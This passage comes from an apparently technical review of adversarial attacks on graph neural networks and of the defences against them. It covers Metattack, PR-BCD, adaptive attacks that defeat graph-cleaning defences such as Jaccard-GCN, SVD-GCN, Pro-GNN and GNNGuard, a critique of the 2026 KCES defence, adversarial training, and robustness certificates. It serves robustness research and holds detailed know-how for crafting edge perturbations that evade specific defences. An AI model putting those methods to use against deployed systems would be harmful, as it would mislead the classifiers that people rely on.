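All these attacks compute a gradient for every pair of nodes, so their memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann say Metattack can handle graphs of up to about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Pubmed is about that size, and they ran only the summed-gradient version on it, which raised the error from 13.8% to 16.4%. For a network of 2.4 million products, the full adjacency matrix would take up 24 terabytes, although a list of the edges fits into 2.5 gigabytes.

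Geisler and colleagues avoid the full matrix by working on a random block of node pairs at a time. Their attack, PR-BCD, takes a PGD step on the pairs in the block, replaces those whose value has dropped to zero with new random pairs, and keeps the rest. After a fixed number of steps, it stops replacing pairs and only refines the values of those in the block. PR-BCD never evaluates most of the pairs in a large graph, but it works as long as it finds enough harmful edges, even if they aren't the best possible ones.

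On Cora-ML, where PGD also fits into memory, working on blocks did not weaken the attack. With 10% of the edges changed and the weights fixed, PGD raised the GCN's error from 17.3% to 33.8%, and PR-BCD raised it to 35.5%. A greedy version that also works on blocks raised it to 37.8%. Xu and colleagues had found PGD stronger than greedy search, but part of that lead may have come from the unsuitable loss they gave the greedy attack.

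On the product network, changing about 2% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a neural network that ignores the links. Geisler and colleagues conclude that GNNs on large graphs are "indeed not robust". However, the network has about 62 million edges, so 2% is more than a million changes, and the attacker in these tests knows the model's weights and the true labels. Such tests are a reasonable way to measure the worst case, but few real attackers could match these conditions.

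The error rate also depends on how the victim was trained. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) varied the distribution of the starting weights and the number of training steps, and found gaps of up to 50% in robustness between initialisation methods. They also derived a bound on how far an attack can move a GCN's output. The bound grows with the size of the starting weights and with training time. In its basic form, it contains a factor of 2^t for each layer, where t is the number of training steps. This factor is about 10^60 after the GCN's usual 200 steps, so the experiments are much better evidence than the bound. Zügner and Günnemann trained each victim ten times on each of five splits. This averages over random draws of the starting weights but does not test the effect of their distribution.

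## Defences that clean or reweight the graph, and the attacks designed for them

Most of the edges that Nettack and Metattack insert join papers on different topics, which tend to have few words in common. A defender can therefore look for suspicious edges and delete them or give them less weight before a GCN uses them. Well-known defences of this kind include Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard. In the original experiments, each recovered much of the accuracy lost to an attack.

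Most of the attackers in those experiments knew nothing about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and can look for harmful edges that pass its filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for seven defences, including these four, and the attacks removed most of the defences' gains.

### Jaccard-GCN: deleting edges between papers with no words in common

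In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019; not the group that introduced SGC) first let a GCN learn a weight for every edge. They used Nettack on a paper that the GCN had classified correctly with high confidence. An ordinary GCN then gave the paper a wrong label with probability 0.998, while the GCN with trainable edge weights gave it the correct label with probability 0.912. The second GCN had learned low weights for most edges between the attacked paper and papers that shared no words with it, all of which the attack had added.

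A fixed rule can do the same job without extra parameters. The Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words they share, divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them:

J = M₁₁/(M₁₀ + M₀₁ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ counts the words the two papers share, M₁₀ counts those found only in the first paper, and M₀₁ counts those found only in the second. If the first paper has 30 words, the second has 29 and they share six, then M₁₀ = 24, M₀₁ = 23 and J = 6/53, or 0.113. Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge with a similarity of 0, or below some small threshold, and trains a GCN on the remaining graph.

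In one example from the study, Nettack deleted a target's edge to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. Jaccard-GCN would remove both new edges, but it cannot restore the deleted one. The threshold also has to stay low, since a threshold of 0.12 would have removed the genuine edge even if Nettack had left it in place.

Wu and colleagues attacked 40 targets on each of two graphs, Citeseer and one they call Cora-ML, although the sizes they list for it are those of Cora. After Nettack, an undefended GCN classified 2.5% of the targets correctly on each graph. With the defence, it classified 60% correctly on Cora and 77.5% on Citeseer. Against three gradient attacks, the defended GCN classified 62.5% to 77.5% correctly on Cora and 77.5% to 82.5% on Citeseer. On the clean graphs, the defence changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points,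 though this comparison leaves out training runs with unusually low accuracy.

They concluded that the defence does not depend on the attack. But all four attacks mostly relied on the same kind of edge, and none was designed to account for the defence removing edges between papers with no shared words.

Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, in which they restricted Nettack to edges that the filter would keep. Gradient attacks did not need this change, because the gradient is zero for any edge that the filter removes. The filter leaves an attacker many edges to choose from. If two papers each had 30 words drawn at random from Cora's list of 1,433, they would have about a 47% chance of sharing at least one. The chance is probably higher for real papers, because some words are common.

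The edges in the adaptive attack joined papers of different classes as often as edges chosen against an undefended GCN did. A shared word is therefore weak evidence that two papers are on the same topic. Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same weakness on the large citation network ogbn-arxiv. The features there are not words, and they replaced Jaccard similarity with cosine similarity. This gave some protection against edges chosen for an ordinary GCN, but against an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence. They ran that test with only one random seed.

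### SVD-GCN: keeping the strongest patterns in the graph

SVD-GCN does not look at words when it cleans the edges. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where u_k and v_k are vectors of length 1 and the singular values σ_k measure the strength of each pattern, in decreasing order. A strong pattern might be a large group of papers that cite one another. The defence keeps the first r terms and passes their sum to the GCN in place of A. This low-rank matrix no longer consists of zeros and ones, and it can give a small weight to pairs of papers that have no edge.

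In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues noticed that Nettack barely changes a graph's large singular values, which they attributed to the small number of edges it changes. With its usual budget, a direct attack on a target of degree d changes d + 2 edges, all of which meet at the target. On their own, these changes form a star whose largest singular value is √(d + 2), or about 2.4 for a paper with four edges. They argued that if σ_r is larger than this, keeping only r terms should discard the attack. With r = 10, they estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes have too many edges for the argument to apply.

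This reasoning is incomplete because the direction of a change matters as well as its size. A small change survives if it lines up with one of the patterns the defence keeps. The argument would also apply to the target's genuine edges, which form a star whose largest singular value is only √d. These edges survive only to the extent that they belong to a larger pattern, which may explain why the defence lowers accuracy on clean graphs.

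The table gives the fraction of targets that the GCN classified correctly. The defence used r = 10 and applied the same approximation to the feature matrix.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN after Nettack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06–0.09 |
| SVD-GCN, clean graph | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| SVD-GCN after Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SVD-GCN after LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

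Unusually for the time, Entezari and colleagues designed an attack, LowBlow, against their own defence, SVD-GCN. LowBlow takes Nettack's changes and replaces their strongest patterns with those of the original graph, so that the low-rank approximation keeps the changes. Entezari and colleagues did not consider its success a serious problem, because LowBlow visibly alters the degree distribution. When they kept only the changes that preserved this distribution, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values. They concluded that SVD-GCN works against attacks that nobody would notice.

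LowBlow also changes the weights of many pairs of nodes by fractions, so it does not respect a budget of added and deleted edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for an attack that does. The decomposition reacts so strongly to small changes that its gradients are of little use, and they replaced it with a simpler estimate of how much of each change survives. For every node i, they calculated

P_ii = Σ_k v_k(i)²,

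where the sum runs over the r patterns that the defence keeps. This score is close to 1 if the node is prominent in those patterns and close to 0 if it is not. A change to the edge between i and j then counts with the weight (P_ii + P_jj)/2.

The earlier graph with 99 nodes around a hub shows which edges pass through SVD-GCN's filter. Two patterns describe this graph exactly and give the hub a score of 1 and every other node a score of 1/99. A change to an edge at the hub therefore has a weight of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 for a new edge between two outer nodes. In real graphs too, the successful attacks on SVD-GCN linked nodes that had many edges.

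The first working version of the attack took about three days. In the two global settings, the attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% by poisoning with 2.5% of the edges changed, and to 9% by evasion with 5% changed. Assigning every paper to the largest topic would give a higher accuracy than either. Compared with attacks on an ordinary GCN, the attack changed the large singular values more and the small ones less.

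Mujkanovic and colleagues did not require the attack to preserve the degree distribution, so their result does not strictly refute the claim about unnoticeable changes. They object to this requirement because a defender who sees only the attacked graph has no clean graph to compare it with. Zügner and Günnemann had also found that the requirement barely weakens Metattack.

### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the weights together

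Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph once, before training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, expected a single pass to miss carefully chosen edges and proposed Pro-GNN, which goes on correcting the graph while the GCN trains. They observed that Metattack raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, enlarges its singular values and connects papers with very different words. Pro-GNN therefore looks for a new matrix S of edge weights between 0 and 1 that reverses these effects. It minimises

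‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + λ tr(XᵀL̂X) + γL₀,

where α, β, λ and γ set the importance of the terms. The first term keeps S close to the graph that the defender received. ‖S‖₁ adds up all the edge weights, so penalising it removes edges, and ‖S‖_* adds up the singular values, so penalising it lowers the rank. The fourth term, in which L̂ is the normalised Laplacian of S, grows when an edge joins nodes with different features. It is the smoothness penalty from Laplacian regularisation, but here it acts on the edges instead of on the classifier's outputs. L₀ is the GCN's loss on the labelled nodes.

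Training alternates between S and the GCN's weights. For S, it takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, subtracts a small amount from each singular value, subtracts another from each entry, and sets any negative results to zero. If the amount is 0.5, for example, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.3 become 4.5, 1.5 and 0. It then takes several ordinary training steps on the weights with S fixed.

The table shows the accuracy on Cora in percent after Metattack changed up to a quarter as many edges as the graph contains.

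| Edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 47.5 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 80.6 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 58.9 | 52.1 |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.7 |

At the largest budget, the GCN scored 62.1% when Jin and colleagues removed all the edges, so Pro-GNN was the only method in the table that still benefited from the graph. On two other graphs, Pubmed and PolBlogs, it learned much smaller weights for the attacker's edges than for genuine ones. The penalty on the singular values helped most when each penalty was tested alone. A version that cleaned the graph before training the GCN did well at high budgets but failed at low ones.

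Mujkanovic and colleagues needed several techniques to defeat Pro-GNN. The edges they found by PGD worked only if the victim started training from the same random seed as the attacker's copy, so they trained several copies from different seeds and picked one at random for each step. They left the penalty on the singular values out of the copies because it is slow to compute and has no usable gradient, but they ran the final test on the complete defence. The search also needed random restarts and, for poisoning, a good starting point, which they took from an attack on an ordinary GCN.

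This attack succeeded, so the penalties made Pro-GNN less robust than the results against Metattack suggest. The effort needed to develop the attack does not protect Pro-GNN either, because much of it went into getting the optimisation to work, and an attacker could reuse the result.

### GNNGuard: giving dissimilar neighbours less weight

Zhang and Zitnik's *GNNGuard* (2020) introduced the method of that name as an addition to existing graph neural networks. GNNGuard repeats the similarity check before every layer, so in the second layer it compares the hidden values that the GCN has computed instead of the original words. The released code differs from the formulas in the paper, so Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the code.

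For every edge, the code calculates the cosine similarity of the two nodes and removes the edge if the result is below 0.1. It then divides the remaining similarities at each node by their sum. The node itself receives a share of 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of neighbours left. The weight of each connection is e raised to the power of its share. For a node with three neighbours, the first layer gives the following weights before the usual normalisation by degree.

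| Connection | Cosine similarity | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| Second neighbour | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.40 |
| Third neighbour | 0.05 | removed | 0 |
| The node itself | – | 0.33 | 1.40 |

The first neighbour is twice as similar as the second but receives only 1.4 times the weight. Since every share lies between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another, so most of the defence's effect comes from the threshold. Later layers combine the new weights with those from the previous layer, in a proportion the network learns.

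Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against influencer attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the target itself. They reported that it raised accuracy by an average of 22.6% over no defence, across five networks and four datasets, and beat earlier defences by an average of 8.77%. On Cora, the attack lowered one network's accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. GNNGuard brought it back to 66.5%, compared with 52.0% for the Jaccard filter and 42.5% for the low-rank approximation. On Citeseer, accuracy with GNNGuard reached 73.5%, higher than the 71.6% on the clean graph.

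In the first layer, an attacker's edge can pass the threshold if the two papers share a few words. Three shared words are enough for the earlier pair of papers, which have 30 and 29 words, because 3/√(30 × 29) is 0.102. To find such edges by gradient, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to keep the threshold from blocking the gradient for pairs below it. They also changed a small constant that made the calculation unstable.

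The resulting attacks connected nodes with very similar features. They also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models did, though most changes were still insertions. Deletion suits an attack on GNNGuard because the defence can lower an edge's weight but cannot restore a missing edge. GNNGuard still blocked some of the most damaging edges and forced the attacker to use others, since more of the attacker's edges joined papers of the same class than in attacks on an undefended GCN.

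### The 2022 re-test

Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted to know whether these were isolated failures. They sorted 49 published defences by whether each tries to improve the graph, the training or the network's architecture. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to test, preferring highly cited methods with public code, so they are unlikely to have picked only weak ones. They left out adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs.

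Besides the four defences above, they tested three that alter the network or its training:

- RGCN gives each hidden value a mean and a variance and reduces the influence of values with a high variance.
- GRAND blanks out the features of random nodes during training and rewards the network for making the same predictions each time.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the sum over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so that a few unusual neighbours have less effect.

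They attacked every defence with global attacks on the whole test set and local attacks on one node, using both evasion and poisoning for each. The global budget went up to 15% of the edges. For the local attacks, they chose 120 target nodes per split, each with between one and 25 edges, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. They used Citeseer and a graph they call Cora-ML. Cora-ML has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, the same size as the largest component of Cora that Jin and colleagues used, so it is called Cora below.

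Untuned defences were often fragile, so the study first adjusted their settings to make them more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph. It tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Many defences are modified GCNs, and comparing them with a poorly tuned GCN would have made them look better.

#### Meta-PGD

For poisoning attacks, the study introduced Meta-PGD, which follows the gradient through training, like Metattack, but can reconsider its choices, like PGD. It repeats the step

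P ← Π(P + η∇_P ℓ(A + P, θ(A + P))),

where P holds fractional changes to the edges, ℓ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and the step size η and the projection Π work as in PGD. The weights θ(A + P) come from training a model on the altered graph. The attack ends with random draws of whole edges, as PGD does.

The search can stall if it starts from an unchanged graph, so it often helps to start from edges found for another model. Meta-PGD was slightly stronger than Metattack overall, though not in every case. Metattack's strength also depended on the optimiser used inside it. It was one of the two strongest methods with plain gradient descent, but with Adam, the usual choice for a GCN, it was weaker than an evasion attack whose edges were reused for poisoning.

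For local attacks, a simple search often worked best. It tests every change to a single edge at the target or its neighbours directly on the defended model and keeps the most damaging one. The search is slow, but it needs no gradient or surrogate model, so it works on any defence.

#### Accuracy over all budgets

The ranking of two defences can depend on the budget, so the study also measured accuracy over a range of budgets. For each budget, it took the lowest accuracy that any attack had caused with that many changes or fewer. The resulting curve never rises as the budget grows. The attacks included those designed for the other defences, though these seldom lowered the curve much.

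For local attacks, the score is the area under this curve. Global attacks need a sensible place to stop, because accuracy keeps falling even at absurdly high budgets. The study stopped where the defender would do better to ignore the graph altogether, and counted only the area above the accuracy a of an ordinary neural network that sees no edges:

RAUC = ∫₀^b₀ (c(b) − a) db

Here c(b) is the accuracy at budget b, and b₀ is the budget at which accuracy falls to a. The study then rescales the result so that 0% means no better than ignoring the graph and 100% means perfect accuracy.

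In Jin and colleagues' results on Cora, accuracy without edges was 62.1%. The GCN's accuracy fell to this level at an attack budget of about 17.7% of edges, and the area between its curve and the 62.1% line up to that point was 178, in percentage points of accuracy times percent of edges. Pro-GNN was still above the line at a budget of 25%, and its area up to there was 384. By this measure, Pro-GNN looked more than twice as robust as the GCN against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

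### How much robustness was left

Adaptive attacks lowered the area scores by about 40% on average, compared with attacks designed for an ordinary GCN, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases. This is a relative loss, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the robustness reported in the original publications as roughly 40% too optimistic. However, their estimate comes from comparing two kinds of attack in their own experiments, where the global non-adaptive attacks were already stronger than those in most earlier work.

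Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. Results were similar for attacks on single targets, where most defences brought little or no gain. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept part of their advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had reported. Results also varied by dataset, with GRAND doing well on Citeseer but less convincingly on Cora. Since researchers develop most defences on these same graphs, results on unfamiliar ones could be worse.

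The comparison with the GCN is probably not unfair to the defences. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. Researchers have refined attacks on the GCN for years, whereas the attacks on the seven defences were new. Future attacks are therefore more likely to lower the defences' scores than the GCN's.

Models that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to be more robust under attack, whereas in image recognition accuracy often comes at the expense of robustness. The study also qualifies an earlier explanation of which nodes are vulnerable. When the attack budget was proportional to the target's degree, attacks succeeded about as often on targets with one edge and a budget of one change as on targets with five edges and a budget of five.

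### Whether attackers know the defence

The adaptive attacker in these tests knows the graph, the labels, the defence and the trained weights. Real attackers rarely know all of this, so attacks transferred from another model remain relevant to security, as Mujkanovic and colleagues themselves note. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks built to defeat a particular defence from their 2026 benchmark, reasoning that neither side usually knows the other's method. Under those conditions the older defences can look strong, as GNNGuard did against Nettack in that benchmark.

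An attacker can use this research even without knowing the exact defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the edges designed for each model on all the others. The attack made for a given model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases, but many defences were also vulnerable to edges designed for a different one, particularly those made for Pro-GNN. Someone who suspects that a website filters its graph could therefore prepare an attack on Pro-GNN and have a reasonable chance of success against another filter.

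The study released its altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust in the worst case, but one that passes may still be vulnerable. SVD-GCN was the weakest of the seven defences once an attacker knew how it worked, yet it would have passed part of this test if the collection had not included the graphs made to attack it.

In the benchmark's one limited test of an attacker with more knowledge, Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD both with a fixed surrogate and directly against the defended models, and found only marginal differences. This is weak evidence that knowing the defence helps an attacker little, because a defence can block the gradients that the attack relies on. The attack on GNNGuard showed that a threshold can do this for the edges an attacker should consider, so a gradient attack may look weak until someone removes the obstacle.

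### A defence from 2026

A defence published in November 2026 shows how far the standard has spread. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, delete edges before training, as Jaccard-GCN does, but choose them by their effect on a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Their method, KCES, first multiplies the features by Â and scales each node's row to length 1. For two nodes whose rows have the dot product s, it calculates the similarity

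H_ij = s(π − arccos s)/(2π),

which is 1/2 for identical rows and 0 for rows with nothing in common. The complexity of a graph with N nodes is then 2yᵀH⁻¹y/N, where y holds the labels as numbers. Since most labels are unknown, KCES groups the nodes by their features and uses the groups as labels.

For two nodes with s = 0.5, H has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere. The complexity is 3 if both nodes have the label 1, and 6 if one has the label 1 and the other −1. Labels are therefore harder to learn when similar nodes have different ones. An edge between papers on different topics tends to cause this, because Â mixes their features. KCES scores each edge by how much removing it changes the complexity, and deletes the highest-scoring edges. It tries deleting between 10% and 90% of the edges and uses the percentage that works best on the validation nodes.

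Jia and colleagues derive the method from a bound on the test error, but the bound does not justify the deletions. After an edge with score k is removed, the error is at most the square root of the original complexity, plus √k, plus a small term, so a higher score weakens the guarantee. The score also does not show whether the complexity went up or down, so a helpful edge can score as high as a harmful one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and rely on experiments, in which Metattack produced more high-scoring edges and deleting those edges worked better than deleting random ones.

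The table gives the accuracy on Cora in percent. PGD and Metattack each change 25% of the edges. The PGD column uses Xu and colleagues' version, which alternates between edges and weights. The Nettack column covers only targets with more than ten edges.

| | Clean | Nettack | PGD | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.7 | 57.8 | 60.7 | 53.1 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 82.7 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| SVD-GCN | 78.2 | 74.7 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
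| Pro-GNN | 85.2 | 69.7 | 64.7 | 63.4 |
| GNNGuard | 78.9 | 62.7 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| KCES with a GCN | 84.0 | 82.2 | 78.4 | 83.0 |

Metattack lowered accuracy with KCES by only one point, while GPR-GAE, a 2025 defence that reconstructs the graph with a neural network, scored 56.2% in the same test. On ogbn-arxiv, KCES reached 58.6% after PR-BCD changed 10% of the edges, compared with 69.3% on the clean graph. KCES took 6.4 seconds to clean Pubmed and train a GCN, while Pro-GNN took more than two hours.

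Some figures depend heavily on the set-up. For the same attack, dataset and budget, Jin and colleagues had measured 60.8% for Jaccard-GCN and 69.7% for Pro-GNN, which puts the two in the opposite order. KCES scored between 79.9% and 81.3% in a separate test of its grouping step, somewhat below its 83.0% in the main comparison.

The larger gap is that none of the attacks in the main experiments (random changes, DICE, Nettack, Metattack and two forms of PGD) takes the deletion rule into account. The results therefore support the claim that KCES removes the edges that existing attacks tend to add, as Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN also did in their first experiments. Jia and colleagues do not cite the 2022 re-test.

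An adaptive test would not be hard to set up. The attacker could calculate the scores and choose only edges that rank too low for deletion, as in the attack on Jaccard-GCN. Not knowing how the defender groups the nodes would probably matter little, since KCES gave similar results with two to 30 groups. Because the score ignores the direction of the change, an attacker might also try to raise the scores of genuine edges so that the defence deletes them.

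## Robust training and proofs of robustness

Defences that clean the graph lost most of their benefit once attackers knew how they worked. Adversarial training instead changes the GCN's weights by training it on attacked graphs. A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Training on the worst allowed graph

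Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ max_(G′ ∈ B(G)) Σ_(labelled i) ℓ(f_θ(G′)_i, y_i),

where B(G) contains every graph the attacker can make from G within the budget, and ℓ is the loss at one node. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked graph.

Finding the worst graph exactly is impractical, so Xu and colleagues alternated between attacking the graph and training the weights. In each of 1,000 rounds, they ran 20 steps of their PGD attack to look for edge changes that made the model perform worse with its current weights, then took a gradient step to improve the weights on the changed graph. They also doubled the number of hidden values to 32 because the model had to fit many graphs.

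With 5% of the edges changed after training, this lowered the GCN's error from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. The error on the clean graphs hardly changed. The table gives the error on Cora for other combinations of budgets.

| Training | No attack | Attack on 5% of edges | Attack on 10% | Attack on 15% | Attack on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
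| Adversarial, at 5% | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| Adversarial, at 10% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial, at 15% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial, at 20% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

At each attack budget, the model trained for that budget has the lowest error. Training at 5% removes more than half of the errors that a 5% attack adds, but it barely helps against a 10% attack. Xu and colleagues recommend training at 10%, which lowers accuracy on the clean graph by about one point.

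A later test on Cora found a much worse trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. In *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, Wang, Pang and Dong (2023) attacked a GCN with a version of PGD that concentrates on vulnerable nodes, then retrained the GCN on the attacked graph. Accuracy under attack rose from 73% to 76%, while accuracy on the clean graph fell from 84% to 73%. The retrained model was more accurate on the attacked graph than on the clean one, so it had probably adapted to that one set of changes. Xu and colleagues kept updating the attack during training, which may be why their model lost so little accuracy on the clean graph.

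### Remembering the clean graph

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) objected to how earlier studies tested adversarial training. Those studies trained the model on the clean graph, including the test nodes, and the attacker then changed only the edges. A program could therefore store the clean graph during training and substitute it for whatever graph it later received. Its accuracy under attack would equal its clean accuracy at any attack budget, and Gosch and colleagues proved that this solves the min-max problem optimally. But the program would be useless on a graph that had really changed, for instance because new papers had appeared. The ploy works only against evasion attacks, since a model trained on a poisoned graph has no clean graph to store.

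A GCN cannot store a graph so literally, but self-training gives it a similar advantage. A first model trains on the known labels and predicts the rest, then a second model trains on all nodes, using those predictions as labels. Xu and colleagues' training included this step. The predicted labels come from the clean graph, so they give the second model information from that graph about each test node.

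Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training on Cora and found that self-training accounted for most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and attack strengths.

They then pushed the flaw to its limit with GPRGNN, a network that processes each node's features separately and mixes the results H only at the end:

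softmax(Σ_k γ_k Â^k H)

GPRGNN learns its filter coefficients γ_k during training, whereas a GCN's filter is fixed. If γ₀ is large and the other coefficients are near zero, the edges have almost no effect on GPRGNN's predictions. After self-training and adversarial training with a budget as large as the number of edges, its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had memorised which words went with which predicted label.

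### A test with unseen nodes

To close the loophole, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and added them only for evaluation. They also questioned the size of the attacker's budget. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML means 399 changes, although most papers have fewer than three edges. (Gosch and colleagues give 798, apparently because each edge has two entries in A.) The attacker can therefore replace all the neighbours of many papers, and the original labels of those papers may then no longer be correct.

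Their attack LR-BCD therefore adds a limit for every node, usually half its number of edges, rounded down. It works like PR-BCD, the attack on random blocks of node pairs, but considers candidate changes from most to least promising and skips any that would exceed either node's limit. Under this limit, a paper with one edge cannot gain or lose any, while Nettack's original budget would have allowed three changes.

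The table gives accuracy on Citeseer in percent. Both attacks use knowledge of the model, and the number of edges each can change is at most 25% of the number the test nodes have. Adversarial training used LR-BCD with a limit of 20%.

| Model | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
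| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training therefore works on unseen nodes, without the loss of clean accuracy that Wang, Pang and Dong found. The GCN gains 8 to 11 points but remains less robust than Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the sum over neighbours with a smooth median. GPRGNN gains more because training can also adjust its filter. These figures are averages over three splits, with standard errors of up to 4.6 points.

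The adjustable filter can also learn to ignore the graph's edges almost entirely. This happened when GPRGNN was trained on the karate club network with no limit on the changes per node. With the limit in place, GPRGNN continued to use the edges. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that a model that nearly ignores the edges is robust but of little use as a graph network. They conclude that the set of changes allowed during training has to suit the application.

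### Bounding the margin under feature changes

A model that survives these attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first proof of robustness for a GCN. The proof covers changes to words, with the edges fixed. The attacker may add or remove up to Q words in total across the papers within two steps of the target, and the number changed in any one paper may be at most 1% of the number of features. If the smallest classification margin over all allowed changes is positive, no such attack can change the label.

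The exact minimum is hard to compute because words are either present or absent and the ReLU makes the problem non-convex, so Zügner and Günnemann compute a lower bound on it. For every hidden value, they find the lowest input R and the highest input S to the ReLU that the attacker could produce. To find S, they rank the possible word changes by how much each would raise the input, after weighting by Â, and add up the Q largest increases. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU either passes the input through or returns zero, and both cases are linear.

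If R is negative and S positive, they replace the ReLU with a triangle. For an input x, the output h may take any value that satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ S(x − R)/(S − R).

The true output is always in the triangle, so the relaxed problem includes everything a real attacker could do and more. Its minimum is therefore never higher than the true minimum, and if the relaxed minimum is positive, the node is safe.

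This can fail even when a node is robust. Suppose a margin equals 0.4 + h₁ − h₂, where both hidden values are the ReLU of the same input, and the attacker can move that input anywhere between −1 and 1. The two hidden values always cancel, so the true margin stays at 0.4. In the relaxed problem, an input of 0 can give any output from 0 to 0.5, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5 give a margin of −0.1, and the proof fails.

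Allowing fractional changes to words also turns the problem into a linear programme. Zügner and Günnemann proved that this does not change the optimal value, because some optimal solution changes only whole words. They speed up the calculation by using the dual problem, in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound, so a single good guess can replace optimisation. On Cora-ML, this lowers the average certified budget by only half a word.

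The dual also gives a set of potentially harmful changes. If these changes alter the label that the real GCN predicts, this proves that the node is not robust. Together, the proofs of robustness and non-robustness left at most 30% of nodes undecided at any budget.

With a budget of 12 words, two-thirds of the nodes in Citeseer were provably vulnerable under an ordinary GCN, and only 17% were provably safe. The bound is differentiable, so training can raise it. Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty for every node whose guaranteed margin falls short of a target, which they set higher for labelled nodes than for the rest. The table compares this robust training with ordinary training.

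| | Certified at 12 words, ordinary | Certified at 12 words, robust | Average certified budget, ordinary | Average certified budget, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 6.8 | 18.5 |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 16.4 | 35.6 |
| Pubmed | 15% | 63% | 5.8 | 47.6 |

Accuracy on the unlabelled nodes stayed the same or rose by one percentage point. Zügner and Günnemann overstate their result when they write that an attack with up to 12 changes "cannot do any harm" to the robust Citeseer model, since 24% of its nodes have no certificate. A certificate also guarantees only that a predicted label will not change, not that it is correct. On Citeseer and Cora-ML, the share of nodes with certificates is higher than the model's accuracy, so some certified labels must be wrong.

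The concern about unseen nodes applies here too, because the penalty covers the same unlabelled nodes that are counted in the table. When training applied the penalty only to labelled nodes, the certified share on Citeseer was 54%. The proofs are valid either way, but papers added after training might be certified less often.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses a different method, abstract interpretation, which passes a whole region of possible inputs through the network and tracks every output that could result. It covers both the robustness of single nodes and the collective robustness of the whole graph. Collective robustness matters because an attacker with one shared budget cannot use all of it on every node.

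### Limiting the weights

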